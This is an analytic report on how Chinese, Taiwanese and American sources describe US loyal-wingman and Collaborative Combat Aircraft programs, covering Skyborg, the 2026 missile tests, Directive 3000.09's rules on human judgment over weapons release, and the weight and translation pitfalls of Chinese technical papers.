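# Chinese military analyses of American loyal-wingman and Collaborative Combat Aircraft programs

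## What are the American wingman programs, and who decides when their drones fire?

Through its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) program, the United States Air Force is buying armed jet drones that will fly in formation with its crewed fighters, carry missiles for them and go first into the most dangerous airspace. Officers, missile designers and aircraft engineers in China have published papers on CCA; on Skyborg, a research program that built and flew software for such drones; on trials in which AI pilots flew fighters; and on Directive 3000.09, the US defense department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. This section sets out the American record so that readers can judge how accurately the Chinese papers describe it.

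### Wingmen, and where a person stands in the loop

In a fighter formation, the wingman flies beside the leader, covers the sky the leader cannot watch, and attacks the targets the leader assigns. A loyal wingman (忠诚僚机) is an uncrewed aircraft that fills this role, flying with a crewed fighter and taking tasks from it. Manned-unmanned teaming (有人/无人机协同) is the broader term for crewed and uncrewed aircraft working as one formation.

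During the Skyborg years, DSIAC, a Pentagon-funded information center, wrote that the drones could fly ahead of the crewed aircraft and extend its sensor coverage, fire at targets the human pilots had designated, and absorb enemy missiles that might otherwise hit a crewed fighter. That last job suits only an attritable aircraft, one cheap enough that a commander can accept losing it, though the service hopes to reuse it.

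Arguments about weapons release, meaning the launch of a missile or bomb and the decision that permits it, are usually about where a person stands relative to "the loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. In a single missile shot, for example, a drone flying some way ahead of an F-22 might detect an aircraft that its software classes as hostile.

With a human in the loop (人在环中), the drone sends the track back to the F-22 pilot and fires only after the pilot has looked at it, marked it as a target and given the order. With a human on the loop (人在环上), the pilot has already told the drone to attack hostile aircraft in a set block of airspace. The drone picks the target, shows the pilot its planned attack, and fires unless the pilot cancels in time. With the human outside the loop (人在环外), the drone has only the commander's intent, such as keeping enemy fighters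 away from a tanker for the next hour, and it finds, selects and shoots at targets without a person stepping in.

In practice, if the pilot does nothing, a drone with the pilot in the loop will not fire its missile, while a drone with the pilot on the loop will.

### From Skyborg to Collaborative Combat Aircraft

Skyborg was more a software program than an aircraft program. In 2019 the Department of the Air Force made it one of three initial "Vanguards", priority research programs backed by the whole service, according to *Skyborg*, the Air Force Research Laboratory's own account. It aimed to produce an autonomy system that engineers could move between types of drone, assemble from separate modules and extend to new missions.

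The first flights tested this portability. In April 2021 the software flew a Kratos UTAP-22, and in June it flew an MQ-20 Avenger, a larger jet from a different company, General Atomics. In October 2021 two MQ-20s flew together under the software and exchanged messages to coordinate. AFRL says the aircraft followed navigation commands and stayed inside geofences (preset map boundaries) while people at a ground station monitored both. These behaviors were modest, and AFRL doesn't mention a target or weapon in describing them.

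It was still unsettled at the time how much freedom the software should eventually have, an issue Defense Daily's *Level of Allowed Autonomy Key Question for U.S. Air Force on Skyborg* raised in its headline. According to DSIAC, the policy then was that people are always responsible for lethal decisions, but a commander can be responsible for a shot that nobody individually approved.

When Skyborg ended, its work moved to CCA. *The Department of Defense's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, lists Skyborg among six research projects that prepared the way for CCA. Another was Air Combat Evolution, a program of AI dogfights run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

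The Air Force was under pressure to develop CCA because of the state of its fighter fleet. According to figures from the Mitchell Institute, an airpower think tank, cited by CSIS, the Air Force fleet by 2022 was less than half its 1990 size, and roughly 80 percent of the fighters had outlived their designed service lives. Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, said the next crewed fighter would cost "multiple hundreds of millions" of dollars apiece. General Mark Kelly, who then led Air Combat Command, said in September 2021 that the existing fighters would not succeed in plausible scenarios of a war with China in the Taiwan Strait, which gives Chinese officers good reason to study CCA.

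The Air Force planned $661 million for CCA in fiscal 2024 and asked for $8.9 billion over the following five years. CSIS calculates that the program would cost more in its first two years than its six precursors combined had cost in ten. On April 24, 2024, the Air Force chose General Atomics and Anduril, a young venture-backed company, to build and fly test aircraft. Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman lost that round but could still bid later.

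### Why the Air Force buys the software separately

CCA kept Skyborg's central idea that the software should not be tied to one airframe. The Air Force runs separate competitions for the aircraft and for "mission autonomy", the software that carries out the tactical task. When CSIS wrote about the program, five companies held software contracts, and the Air Force had not named them.

CSIS acknowledges that Apple, SpaceX and the Chinese drone maker DJI successfully design hardware and software together. But a government that buys the two as one package may have to accept weak software to get a good aircraft, or the reverse. A combined contract may also shut out a firm that writes excellent flight software but cannot finance an aircraft factory. As evidence that separating the two can work, CSIS cites Shield AI, which put its Hivemind pilot software on a Kratos Firejet, a jet-powered target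 drone, in 180 days, according to its chief executive.

Another reason is safety certification. Officials must certify that an aircraft is still safe to fly before it can use new flight software, and the process takes so long that programs tend to freeze their software once it is certified. To address this, the Air Force has the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a set of government-owned standards and interfaces that a consortium of more than 30 companies helped develop. It lets engineers separate the software that keeps the aircraft flying from other modules. They can then add or replace those modules without reopening the aircraft's certification, or certify a module by itself. Navy leaders have suggested that their own drones will follow the same architecture. CSIS worries that officials may add so many requirements that the standard limits the range of designs it was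 meant to widen.

Because of this split, two drones that look identical may handle a target differently if one carries a newer module. An outside analyst can therefore learn little about the part a human plays in a drone's attacks from a photograph of the airframe or a count of its missiles.

### Where the program stood in December 2026

The two aircraft are General Atomics' FQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44A Fury. The F stands for fighter and the Q for uncrewed aircraft, and prototypes have a Y in front. Rogoway (2026) reported in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* that the Air Force has ordered both into production as the first batch, Increment 1, and wants at least 500 of them by 2032. Warner reports in *Stars and Stripes* that the YFQ-44A can fly as high as 50,000 feet and at just under the speed of sound, and lists the F-22, F-35, F-15EX and future F-47 as its partners. Anduril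 says its Ohio plant can build up to 150 aircraft a year.

The Fury carries its weapons under the wings, where they add to its radar signature, while the Vengeance can also carry them in an internal bay.

The first report of an F-22 pilot controlling an FQ-44 drone from the cockpit came in October 2026. *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* (Trevithick, 2026) called this a key milestone because the F-22 is to be the first aircraft from which pilots direct CCA drones in the air.

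In separate tests, the YFQ-44A Fury and the YFQ-42A each fired an AIM-120 AMRAAM, the standard American medium-range air-to-air missile, at a "digital" target, which exists only as data. *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) describes the steps that led to the Fury's shot, which the Air Force announced on July 15. Crews first flew the drone with inert missiles to test its handling, then checked the data link between aircraft and weapon, and then fired what appears from its colored bands to have been a live round. The Air Force announced the YFQ-42A's shot at the end of November. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) confirms that the missile came from the internal bay.

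A shot at a digital target can show that the missile separates cleanly and that the chain of commands works from end to end, but not how well the drone, or the person supervising it, tells hostile aircraft from friendly ones in a crowded sky.

The Air Force did not fully explain the operator's role in the July shot. It said at the time that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons." D'Urso reports that the statement also covered the decision to release a weapon, and reads it as a commitment to human oversight of lethal force. Anduril described an "end-to-end, beyond-line-of-sight strike", and Warner writes that the drone locked on to the digital target and fired. None of these accounts specifies where the operator sat or the order of events between the operator's command and the launch. The operator was presumably not an F-22 pilot in flight, since the first report of that kind of control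 came three months later.

The Air Force release that Rogoway quotes on the November shot mentions the operator only when describing earlier flights with inert missiles. Those flights were partly meant to ensure that the aircraft carried out "operator commands" precisely, so a person was sending commands during the rehearsals. A person presumably also commanded the live shot, but the quoted passages do not describe that moment. Both tests are consistent with a human in the loop, but neither public description is detailed enough to prove it.

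### What Directive 3000.09 requires

A department-wide policy backs this assurance. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the current published version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on January 25 of that year. Its central requirement is that designers build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

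The categories in the directive depend on who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, after someone has switched it on, "can select and engage targets" with nothing more from its operator. If an operator can step in and stop the engagement, the weapon is "operator-supervised", but it is still autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only targets that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article on an American law and security site, matches the semi-autonomous category roughly to a human in the loop and the operator-supervised one to a human on the loop. Applied to a wingman drone, the scheme looks like this:

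| Category | What it could mean for a wingman's missile | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The pilot selects a particular enemy flight of four; the drone tracks the four and may time the shots | No, provided the weapon has no mode intended for autonomous use |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The drone selects and attacks aircraft in an assigned area while the pilot watches and can stop it | Yes, except for certain defensive uses against materiel |
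| Autonomous, without supervision | The drone selects and attacks, and no one is in a position to stop it | Yes, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel |

The semi-autonomous category in the first row gives software more freedom than "human in the loop" suggests. The directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon identify potential targets, rank targets already selected and determine the "timing of when to fire" by itself. The operator may also select a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of aircraft, instead of a single target, but not a general class, such as every aircraft of a certain model. A pilot could therefore choose the group and leave the moment of each launch to the software, and the Pentagon would still class the weapon as semi-autonomous.

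Weapons that need senior review go through it twice. The first review comes before formal development, when three officials must approve the project: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that test plans exist, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. The weapon must also keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or request further input from the operator.

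Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official, and the reviewers look for results instead of plans. Training, displays and controls must have been shown to work for the people who will use them, and engineers must be able to reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behavior.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, target sets or expected countermeasures come to differ substantially from those the officials approved. This requirement could matter a good deal for a family of drones built around replaceable modules, if the Air Force ever gave them an autonomous firing mode.

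The directive also exempts some defensive weapons from senior review. An operator-supervised weapon that selects only materiel targets is exempt if it defends a crewed platform against sudden or massed attack, or if it defends a deployed drone. The directive does not mention wingmen by name, but a CCA that shot down missiles aimed at its F-22, or at itself, would seem to come close to these cases.

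In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review at the request of one of the officials involved. The defense act for fiscal 2026 includes a section on notification of such waivers, which AGORA, a database of AI legislation, records as enacted in its entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

### Why "appropriate" judgment is not approval of every shot

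American policy does not require a human in the loop, though it is commonly described that way. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons neither bans them nor requires a human in the loop, and that the phrase did not appear in department policy. The 2023 text does not contain it either. Breaking Defense found that the revision added ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group, but no major new limits on developing such weapons.

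A rule requiring approval for every shot places human judgment just before launch, and an inspector could check compliance by asking whether someone gave the order. The directive allows a commander to exercise judgment earlier. Suppose a commander knows from other sources that only hostile aircraft are flying in an area, sets a twenty-minute limit and activates a weapon that selects its own targets there. Nobody approves the individual shots, but the commander may still have exercised an appropriate level of judgment if the senior officials have approved that weapon for that use.

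American officials intended the phrase to be flexible. In a 2016 statement cited by Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations defended this flexibility by arguing that the right level of human judgment depends on the circumstances, including the time available, the surroundings and the ways a weapon might fail. Outsiders therefore have no fixed standard to hold the Pentagon to. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) notes that the phrase still lacks a clear definition.

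But the directive is stricter in some ways than a rule that a human must approve every shot. It demands realistic testing, displays that trained operators readily understand and clear feedback on what the system is doing. If a pilot pressed "fire" for every missile but worked from a display that hid how unsure the software was, the drone would satisfy the approval rule but could still fail the directive.

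It is not publicly known whether CCA has been through the senior review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson as saying that the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon. If the drones have no mode intended for autonomous firing, they would count as semi-autonomous and would not need the review. The classification therefore depends heavily on intended use. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius, a small attack drone that could plausibly carry out a whole attack by itself, but which Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 leaves the final decision to an operator.

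### A rewrite ordered, and no new text by late September

The Pentagon did not revise the directive in 2025, but on June 5, 2026 President Trump ordered a revision in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defense secretary, 90 days, until September 3, to issue an update and called for a review every year after that. The memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment." It calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which sounds more like having a person on the loop than in it. This hints at the direction of policy, though a definition is limited evidence.

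In a letter published in part by DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), Senator Ruben Gallego warned that hasty changes to the policy could lead to friendly fire, and that an adversary might manipulate badly tested systems into causing an incident.

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the review process into law. Liang reports that the draft would also require that people be able to supervise a weapon, interrupt it and take manual control. A person could supervise and interrupt a weapon without approving each shot. The House committee's version was less detailed and left more to the Pentagon. When Liang wrote, it was uncertain whether the Senate provisions would pass Congress.

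谭 (2026), writing for the state news agency Xinhua in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, relayed to Chinese readers a *Washington Post* report about American and Russian efforts to weaken safety clauses in UN talks on autonomous weapons. 谭 added that Washington had not published a new version of the directive as of late September. Until it does, the 2023 text is the one to compare with Chinese descriptions of American policy.

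### The Air Force's promise is a separate matter

The Air Force has promised that its CCA drones will not use weapons autonomously. On its face, this promise is stricter than the directive, which leaves a route to weapons that choose their own targets and does not require the Air Force to rule out autonomous use. The promise is also narrower, because it covers only one family of drones, while the directive covers every armed service.

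The Air Force's promise does not make clear what "autonomously" means. If the word has the directive's meaning, a pilot could select a group of aircraft as targets and let the drone time the shots without breaking the promise. If the Air Force means that a person orders each launch, that arrangement would break it. The reference to the decision to release a weapon suggests the stricter meaning, but a press statement is less precise than a technical specification. It is also easier to change than a directive. The Air Force could drop the promise while the directive stayed the same, and a CCA with an autonomous firing mode would then need senior approval, an exemption or a waiver. The Pentagon could also loosen the directive while the Air Force still required a pilot's consent for every missile.

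## Who in China writes about these programs, and how much weight do the texts carry?

Claims about Chinese policy are harder to check than claims about American policy, because many of the PLA's key documents are secret, while anyone can download Directive 3000.09. SWP's *The Transformation of the Chinese People’s Liberation Army into a ‘World-class Military’*, a German study, takes the usual approach of ranking the open texts by how much authority they carry, then comparing them with what the PLA visibly does.

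The main Chinese papers about Skyborg and CCA rank fairly low on such a scale. Engineers, academics and a few people in PLA units wrote them for technical journals. The papers are good evidence of what these specialists know about the American programs, but much weaker evidence of what the PLA intends to do.

### From the *Science of Military Strategy* to *Global Times*

The highest-ranking publicly available text is the *Science of Military Strategy* (战略学), a survey of Chinese strategic thought with editions from 1987, 2001, 2013 and 2020. Thirty-five military scholars under a major general wrote the 2013 edition. The book is not formal doctrine, but *China's Evolving Perspectives on Network Warfare*, an American analyst's paper for the Jamestown Foundation, describes it as generally authoritative. The paper also warns that PLA officers who publish articles often represent nobody but themselves.

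Strategic Study India's *Observations on PLA Studies* (2015) summarizes a test that CNA, a US research organization, developed for identifying authoritative PLA books. Such a book usually has principal editors and an editorial committee instead of individually named authors, and the relevant PLA departments have coordinated the text. None of the main papers on American wingmen would pass, since each has one to five named authors and no sign of such coordination.

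*China Military Science* and *PLA Daily* carry less weight than the *Science of Military Strategy*. The first is the journal of the PLA's Academy of Military Science, and the second is the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Defense-industry journals rank lower, followed by state media such as *Global Times*, a nationalist tabloid with an English edition.

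| Source | What it can show about PLA policy | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| *Science of Military Strategy* | Ideas that senior military scholars have agreed to put in print | How the PLA would authorize a shot from a particular drone |
| *China Military Science* | Which arguments senior officers and theorists are having | That the PLA has settled them |
| *PLA Daily* | Themes that the military leadership is content to see in its own newspaper | An order, a budget or a procurement plan |
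| Defense-industry journals | What specialists know, and which technical problems they are working on | What the PLA will buy, or what rules it will set |
| *Global Times* and other state media | What the authorities are happy for the public, including foreigners, to hear | That a weapon works as described |

The 2020 edition of the *Science of Military Strategy* came out before Skyborg's first flight, so it is unlikely to assess CCA. Lower-ranking texts are often more useful on the American drones themselves. An engineer at a fighter institute probably understands uncrewed jets better than the editors of a strategy textbook do, but has no authority to announce how China will use them.

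Journalists sometimes give a text more authority than it has. In February, The Washington Times (2026) reported on an "internal Chinese military report" about the future of air warfare. It was an article that *PLA Daily* had published openly the previous September under the name of Chai Shan, a military author. The US institute that translated the article credited it with "the imprimatur of orthodoxy", which is a fair description of an essay in that newspaper. Publication there means that the editors found the argument acceptable, but not that the military has adopted it as a plan.

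SWP advises reading Chinese analyses and media reports above all as communication with the Communist Party leadership or on its behalf. This advice fits *Global Times* well but seems too strong for a ten-page technical survey in a missile journal, whose likely readers want to know what the Americans are building.

### Who the authors work for

*US Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) Development Analysis* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct study of the program, following CCA from the first concept to flying prototypes. Two of the five authors work at the China Airborne Missile Academy in Luoyang, which develops air-to-air missiles, and two at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an. The fifth, Chen Zhiping, belongs to PLA Unit 94795 in Nantong, near Shanghai. PLA units use such numbers in public in place of their real names, so readers cannot tell from the byline what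 the unit does. Chen's co-authorship does not amount to PLA endorsement of the paper.

A missile academy has two reasons to study CCA. The drone is a future target, and its speed and agility determine how fast and agile a missile must be to hit it. It is also a model for a Chinese drone, which would need missiles to carry. According to their English abstract, Guo and colleagues cover flight performance, autonomy technology, funding and the development roadmap, which would serve either purpose. They give no purpose in the abstract, so any account of their motive is inferred from their employer.

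The case for a defensive motive is stronger for *The United States Military's Manned/Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Collaborative Combat Projects* (2025), by Zhao, Zhao and three colleagues. All five work at the Shanghai Electro-Mechanical Engineering Institute, which develops air-defense missiles and co-publishes *Air & Space Defense*, the journal in which the survey appeared. The abstract opens with the growing ability of America's opponents to keep its forces out of a region, an ability the institute's missiles are meant to provide.

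The journal's editors put the survey in a section on drone teaming and countermeasures, right after a paper on defeating drone swarms. Other papers in the issue cover intercepting one swarm with another and picking out a drone's radar echo. But the paper after the survey is about how a group of drones should plan its own reconnaissance routes, so the purpose is not purely defensive.

The byline lists the survey's first author and corresponding author as engineers in their early thirties with master's degrees. This doesn't count against their knowledge of American programs, but it would be odd to quote them as speaking for the PLA.

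Wang Haifeng is an aircraft designer at the AVIC Chengdu Aircraft Design and Research Institute, which designed the J-20 stealth fighter. According to its abstract, Wang's *Development of high performance collaborative combat UAVs* (2024) makes recommendations on how such drones should develop. In *Key technologies in collaborative airframe-engine design for high performance fighters*, also from 2024, Wang uses operational concepts, including Penetrating Counter Air, to work out what a future fighter must be able to do. Penetrating Counter Air is an American concept for winning control of the air deep inside defended territory.

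*Analysis of Key Capabilities and Technologies for Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2024), by Zhan, Jia and colleagues at two PLA schools, compares projects from several countries and goes as far as proposing numerical specifications for a collaborative combat drone. The drone should withstand turns of 11 to 15 g, where a human pilot can take about 9. Its radar cross-section, a measure of how large it appears to a radar, should be 0.001 to 0.005 square meters from the front and 0.05 to 0.1 from the side and rear.

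These are specifications for building a drone, and three of the four authors are at the National University of Defense Technology. But the fourth is at the Air Force Early Warning Academy, which is concerned with detecting aircraft, and the same figures also matter for detecting the drone. A radar's detection range varies with the fourth root of the target's radar cross-section. A radar that could first detect the drone's side, at 0.1 square meters, from 100 kilometers away would not detect its nose, at 0.001 square meters, until the drone was about 32 kilometers away.

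The same paper can help engineers build a drone or shoot one down, but the author's purpose still matters, especially when the author passes judgment. A designer who praises the American separation of software from airframe may be making a case for doing the same in China. An air-defense engineer who dwells on the data link may be looking for something to jam. Both have a professional reason to take American plans at face value, because a formidable CCA strengthens the case for a Chinese equivalent and for a missile to destroy the American aircraft.

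### The US Air Force's review of Chinese writing

The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *PLA Concepts of UAV Swarms and Manned/Unmanned Teaming* (2025), by Chen and Stewart, reviews this literature in English. It draws on public sources ranging from authoritative PLA texts to unofficial blogs. It begins with strategic documents and the dilemmas they raise about autonomy and command, then covers the operations research and engineering under way in the PLA and the defense industry, and ends with the difficulties that PLA researchers themselves describe.

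The strategic documents are the most relevant part of the review for weapons release, but such documents may be too general to show how a pilot and a drone would divide decisions. If so, an outsider has to rely on technical journals, and when two articles conflict, there may be no more authoritative public text to consult.

Overall, the review describes PLA thinking as still evolving, and the development and adoption of these tactics as uneven or even unverified in practice. The institute belongs to the US Department of the Air Force, which is buying CCA. It has good reason to read Chinese sources closely, but the department also has an interest in Chinese air power looking serious enough to justify new aircraft. The review's conclusion that progress is uneven is easier to believe because it does little to serve that interest.

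However, the review examines how the PLA might use swarms and mixed formations, and was not designed to measure Chinese opinion of CCA. Some other American accounts also rely on it, though this is not obvious. In describing Chinese teaming tactics, CNA's *The Race for Sixth Generation Fighter Supremacy* (2025) draws on writings that the China Aerospace Studies Institute had analyzed. Two American publications that agree about Chinese thinking may therefore both be relying on one reading of the Chinese texts.

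### What the authors cite

Reference lists give some idea of where Chinese specialists get their information. About 15 of the 48 references in Wang's article are documents from US government bodies. They include four Pentagon roadmaps for unmanned systems, published between 2001 and 2011, and *Autonomous Horizons*, a 2015 report by the Air Force's chief scientist on how people and autonomous systems should work together. Another is a 2022 release on CCA from the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board.

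Wang's American sources go well beyond official documents. They include two 2022 Mitchell Institute reports, one on drones for penetrating strikes and the other on a framework for autonomy in uncrewed aircraft, and a technical paper on AlphaDogfight, DARPA's contest between AI pilots in simulated dogfights. Wang did not need special access to find these sources. The entry for a briefing from the Air Force Research Laboratory's munitions directorate still contains a search engine's tracking link, with the search terms readable in it.

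Chinese engineers were writing about military drones long before CCA. In 2003, Li Hanghang and Yang Jianyuan published an article on the use of drones and their technical trends in *Aero Weaponry*. The same journal published the CCA analysis by Guo and colleagues 23 years later. Given this history, a new Chinese paper on a new drone does not by itself signal a change of policy.

Directive 3000.09 is not on the list, but its absence does not show that Wang, a leading Chinese fighter designer, ignores American rules on weapons release. An article about design trade-offs may make no claim that requires citing the directive. Wang could also have learned of the policy second-hand. The four roadmaps are older than the directive, but several of the later American reports deal with autonomy and could have covered it. As a designer at a state institute, Wang may also have read internal briefings that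 cannot be cited in an open journal.

A more recent paper has quite different affiliations. *Operational Paradigm and Intelligent Decision-Making Architecture for Manned–Unmanned Cooperative Air Combat* (Lü, Ding and colleagues, 2026) comes from two schools of the Air Force Engineering University, PLA Unit 93236 and two civilian universities. It proposes a decision-making architecture for mixed formations and tests parts of it in simulation. The article went online on July 24, 2026, in the same aeronautics journal as Wang's. A learned society and Beihang University publish the journal.

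Only four of its 24 references are by authors outside China. Three of those are Mitchell Institute reports from 2022, 2024 and 2025. Wang also cites the 2022 report, which is on penetrating strikes. The paper cites no US government documents and does not cite the directive. For American programs, it relies on Chinese surveys, including the one by Zhao and colleagues, and it also cites Wang's article.

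Two lists are too few to establish a trend, and a paper on software architecture needs Pentagon roadmaps less than a historical survey does. Still, the 2026 paper is further removed from the American originals. If Zhao and colleagues misdescribed an American program, later papers could repeat the mistake without anyone checking the American sources.

A citation is also weak evidence that a text carries weight. The last item Lü and colleagues cite is a local newspaper story inviting visitors to the Zhuhai airshow to "test drive" a J-11 fighter.

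### American claims that return as Chinese analysis

Wang's list also includes American press articles. One, from February 2023, has a headline announcing a Pentagon breakthrough in networking drones, ships, stealth jets and tanks. Another is about General Atomics' Gambit drones, which were to have different airframes built around a common core. A Chinese engineer writing in a journal may repeat a company's claim about its drone from an American news report. An analyst in Washington may then quote the engineer as evidence that Chinese experts are impressed, even though the engineer added no evidence for the claim.

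The Mitchell Institute reports carry the same risk, though it is less obvious. The 2024 report, *The Need for Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Disruptive Air Warfare*, studies the drones but also argues for buying them. A Chinese author who reads its scenarios as American plans may mistake a think tank's recommendation for an Air Force decision.

Claims about Chinese drones can pass through just as many sources. In *協同戰鬥飛行器的發展與運用* (the development and use of Collaborative Combat Aircraft), Dong (2024) describes a Chinese state television program in which a digital simulation showed a J-20 leading three drones, citing a report by a Taiwanese news channel. Dong then writes that the PLA believes combining stealth fighters with such drones will improve its performance in air combat. That may be true, but the evidence Dong offers is a secondhand account of a television simulation.

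### A Taiwanese colonel is not a PLA source

Dong Hualong is a colonel in Taiwan's air force, and the article appeared in that service's bimonthly academic journal. The original uses traditional characters, refers to the mainland government as 中共 (the Chinese Communists) and closes with advice on strengthening Taiwan's defenses. Machine translation removes the most visible of these signs of Taiwanese origin, so someone reading the translation could mistake Dong for a colonel in mainland China's air force.

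Mistaking Dong, a Taiwanese colonel, for a PLA officer would have serious consequences. In a passage on a Mitchell Institute wargame about an invasion of Taiwan, Dong writes that the PLA has no reliable way to tell crewed aircraft from drones, and so would have to send fighters or missiles against both. A reader who made the mistake would take this as a remarkable admission by a PLA colonel, when it is a Taiwanese officer's assumption about the other side in a summary of an American wargame.

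Dong also suggests, without citing a source, that uncrewed wingmen might make up 80 percent of the aircraft in China's next-generation fighter force. The figure would sound like a procurement goal if someone mistakenly attributed it to the PLA.

Vocabulary helps to tell the two apart. Dong calls a CCA a 協同戰鬥飛行器, while Guo and colleagues on the mainland call it a 协同作战飞机. Zhan and colleagues, also on the mainland, write 协同作战无人机, a general term for collaborative combat drones, but their English title uses "Collaborative Combat Aircraft", the name of the American program. A reader searching in English could mistake a set of Chinese design targets for a description of the American aircraft.

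### What gets lost in translation

The Chinese terms 人在环中 (human in the loop), 人在环上 (on the loop) and 人在环外 (out of the loop) differ only in their last character. Engineers also write 人在回路, where 在 can mean either "in" or "on". Translating all four as "human in the loop" erases the distinction. Any claim about Chinese views of weapons release therefore needs the original term, and preferably the sentence around it.

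The China Aerospace Studies Institute quotes a slogan that raises a similar problem. In the institute's translation, the PLA wants to move from a "human-centric fighting force" to one centered on unmanned systems "with humans in support". The Chinese words are 有人为主、无人为辅 and their reverse, and 有人 is also the ordinary word for "crewed". Read that way, the slogan is about whether crewed or uncrewed platforms will do most of the fighting, but English readers could easily take it to mean that machines will make the decisions.

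The English abstracts that Chinese journals print are no substitute for the Chinese ones. The English abstract by Zhao and colleagues contains a recommendation, that the United States "must attempt great importance" to teaming technology, and a compliment, that the American concept "was commended". In the Chinese abstract, they write only that the United States attaches great importance to the technology and that they introduce the concept.

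The English byline of the 2026 paper misprints the lead author's name, Lü Maolong, as "CHEN Si-Yuan Mao-Long", so an English search for the name may miss the paper. Its reference list also gives different English titles for the articles by Wang and by Zhao and colleagues than their journals printed, so anyone counting Chinese papers on CCA by English title could count the same paper twice.

### Which texts an outsider gets to see

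In a guide to research on the PLA, War on the Rocks advises writers to explain which sources they chose and why. The choice has a large effect here because a search for Chinese articles with "CCA" or "US military" in the title finds authors who already thought the American programs worth writing about. An officer who considers the programs irrelevant will probably write about something else, so the search will miss that opinion.

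Secrecy also distorts the sample. An engineer who found a promising way to defeat a CCA probably wouldn't get permission to publish it, while a summary of American press releases and budget documents reveals very little. The open literature therefore probably contains more description of American programs, and less about how to fight them, than what Chinese institutes write for their own use.

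## How do Chinese surveys explain the American programs?

The clearest Chinese explanation of the American wingman programs starts with air defense. According to Zhao and colleagues, America's opponents have become so good at keeping its forces out that its traditional offensive weapons struggle, and Washington hopes that mixed formations, run with the help of AI, will cope better. American officials and analysts give much the same reason, and add that the US Air Force has run short of fighters.

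### What the surveys cover, and when their authors wrote

Two of the five main surveys were published before the Air Force chose the builders of its first two CCA types in April 2024, so they could not assess the aircraft it has since ordered. Zhang Lu, Shao Zhengtu and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Tactical Missile Technology* about the uses and key technologies of American manned-unmanned teaming. Jiang Peng and colleagues (2023) wrote six pages for *Ordnance Industry Automation* on foreign teaming research in general.

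Zhao and colleagues submitted their survey in September 2024, after the Air Force had picked General Atomics and Anduril but before either company's prototype had flown. The survey is seven pages long and covers the American concept of teaming, the high-level planning behind it and the individual projects, so it can't give any one project much room.

*Current Situation and Development Trends and Operational Scenarios of the "Loyal Wingman"* (Yu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) covers Russia, Australia and other countries as well as the United States, then examines how such drones would fight. All four authors are from the Beijing Institute of Electronic System Engineering, and they offer the paper as a reference for research on both attack and defense. Of the five surveys, only the one by Guo and colleagues (2026) came out after both prototypes had flown.

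A sixth paper, *Analysis on the Development and Operation of Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2024), has the most informative abstract. Yang Jiahui and Zhang Yang wrote the paper at the development research center of AVIC, China's state aircraft manufacturer. They treat CCA as a procurement program as much as a weapon, which the missile specialists mostly do not.

### Why Washington wants wingmen

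Zhao and colleagues have in mind what militaries call "anti-access/area denial" defenses, which are meant to keep an enemy's forces out of a region and limit what they can do once inside. They write in their Chinese abstract that the United States is trying to use AI to manage complex tasks and coordinate aircraft precisely in heavily contested airspace.

The Chinese surveys do not name America's opponents. The U.S. Air Force was barely more direct when it announced the April 2024 awards. It placed CCA within Next Generation Air Dominance, a family of crewed and uncrewed aircraft that includes the F-47 fighter, and said the family was meant to "meet the pacing challenge", the Pentagon's usual phrase for China. In an argument for the drones carried by Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Mitchell Institute names China directly. It calls for CCA designed to "disrupt and defeat China's counterair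 operations" and warns that waiting for more distant technology would be dangerously late given the pace of China's buildup.

So far the Chinese and American explanations agree, but the Americans also emphasize the number of aircraft. Penney (2023), in *Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming*, an American article that a Taiwanese military journal translated, argues that years of force cuts left the Air Force without the capacity, lethality and survivability to win against China. Inside Unmanned Systems' *CCA Moves Force Multiplication & Affordable Mass Closer to Reality* describes the drones as part of an "affordable mass" that Air Force Secretary Troy Meink wants to use inside and outside the reach of enemy weapons.

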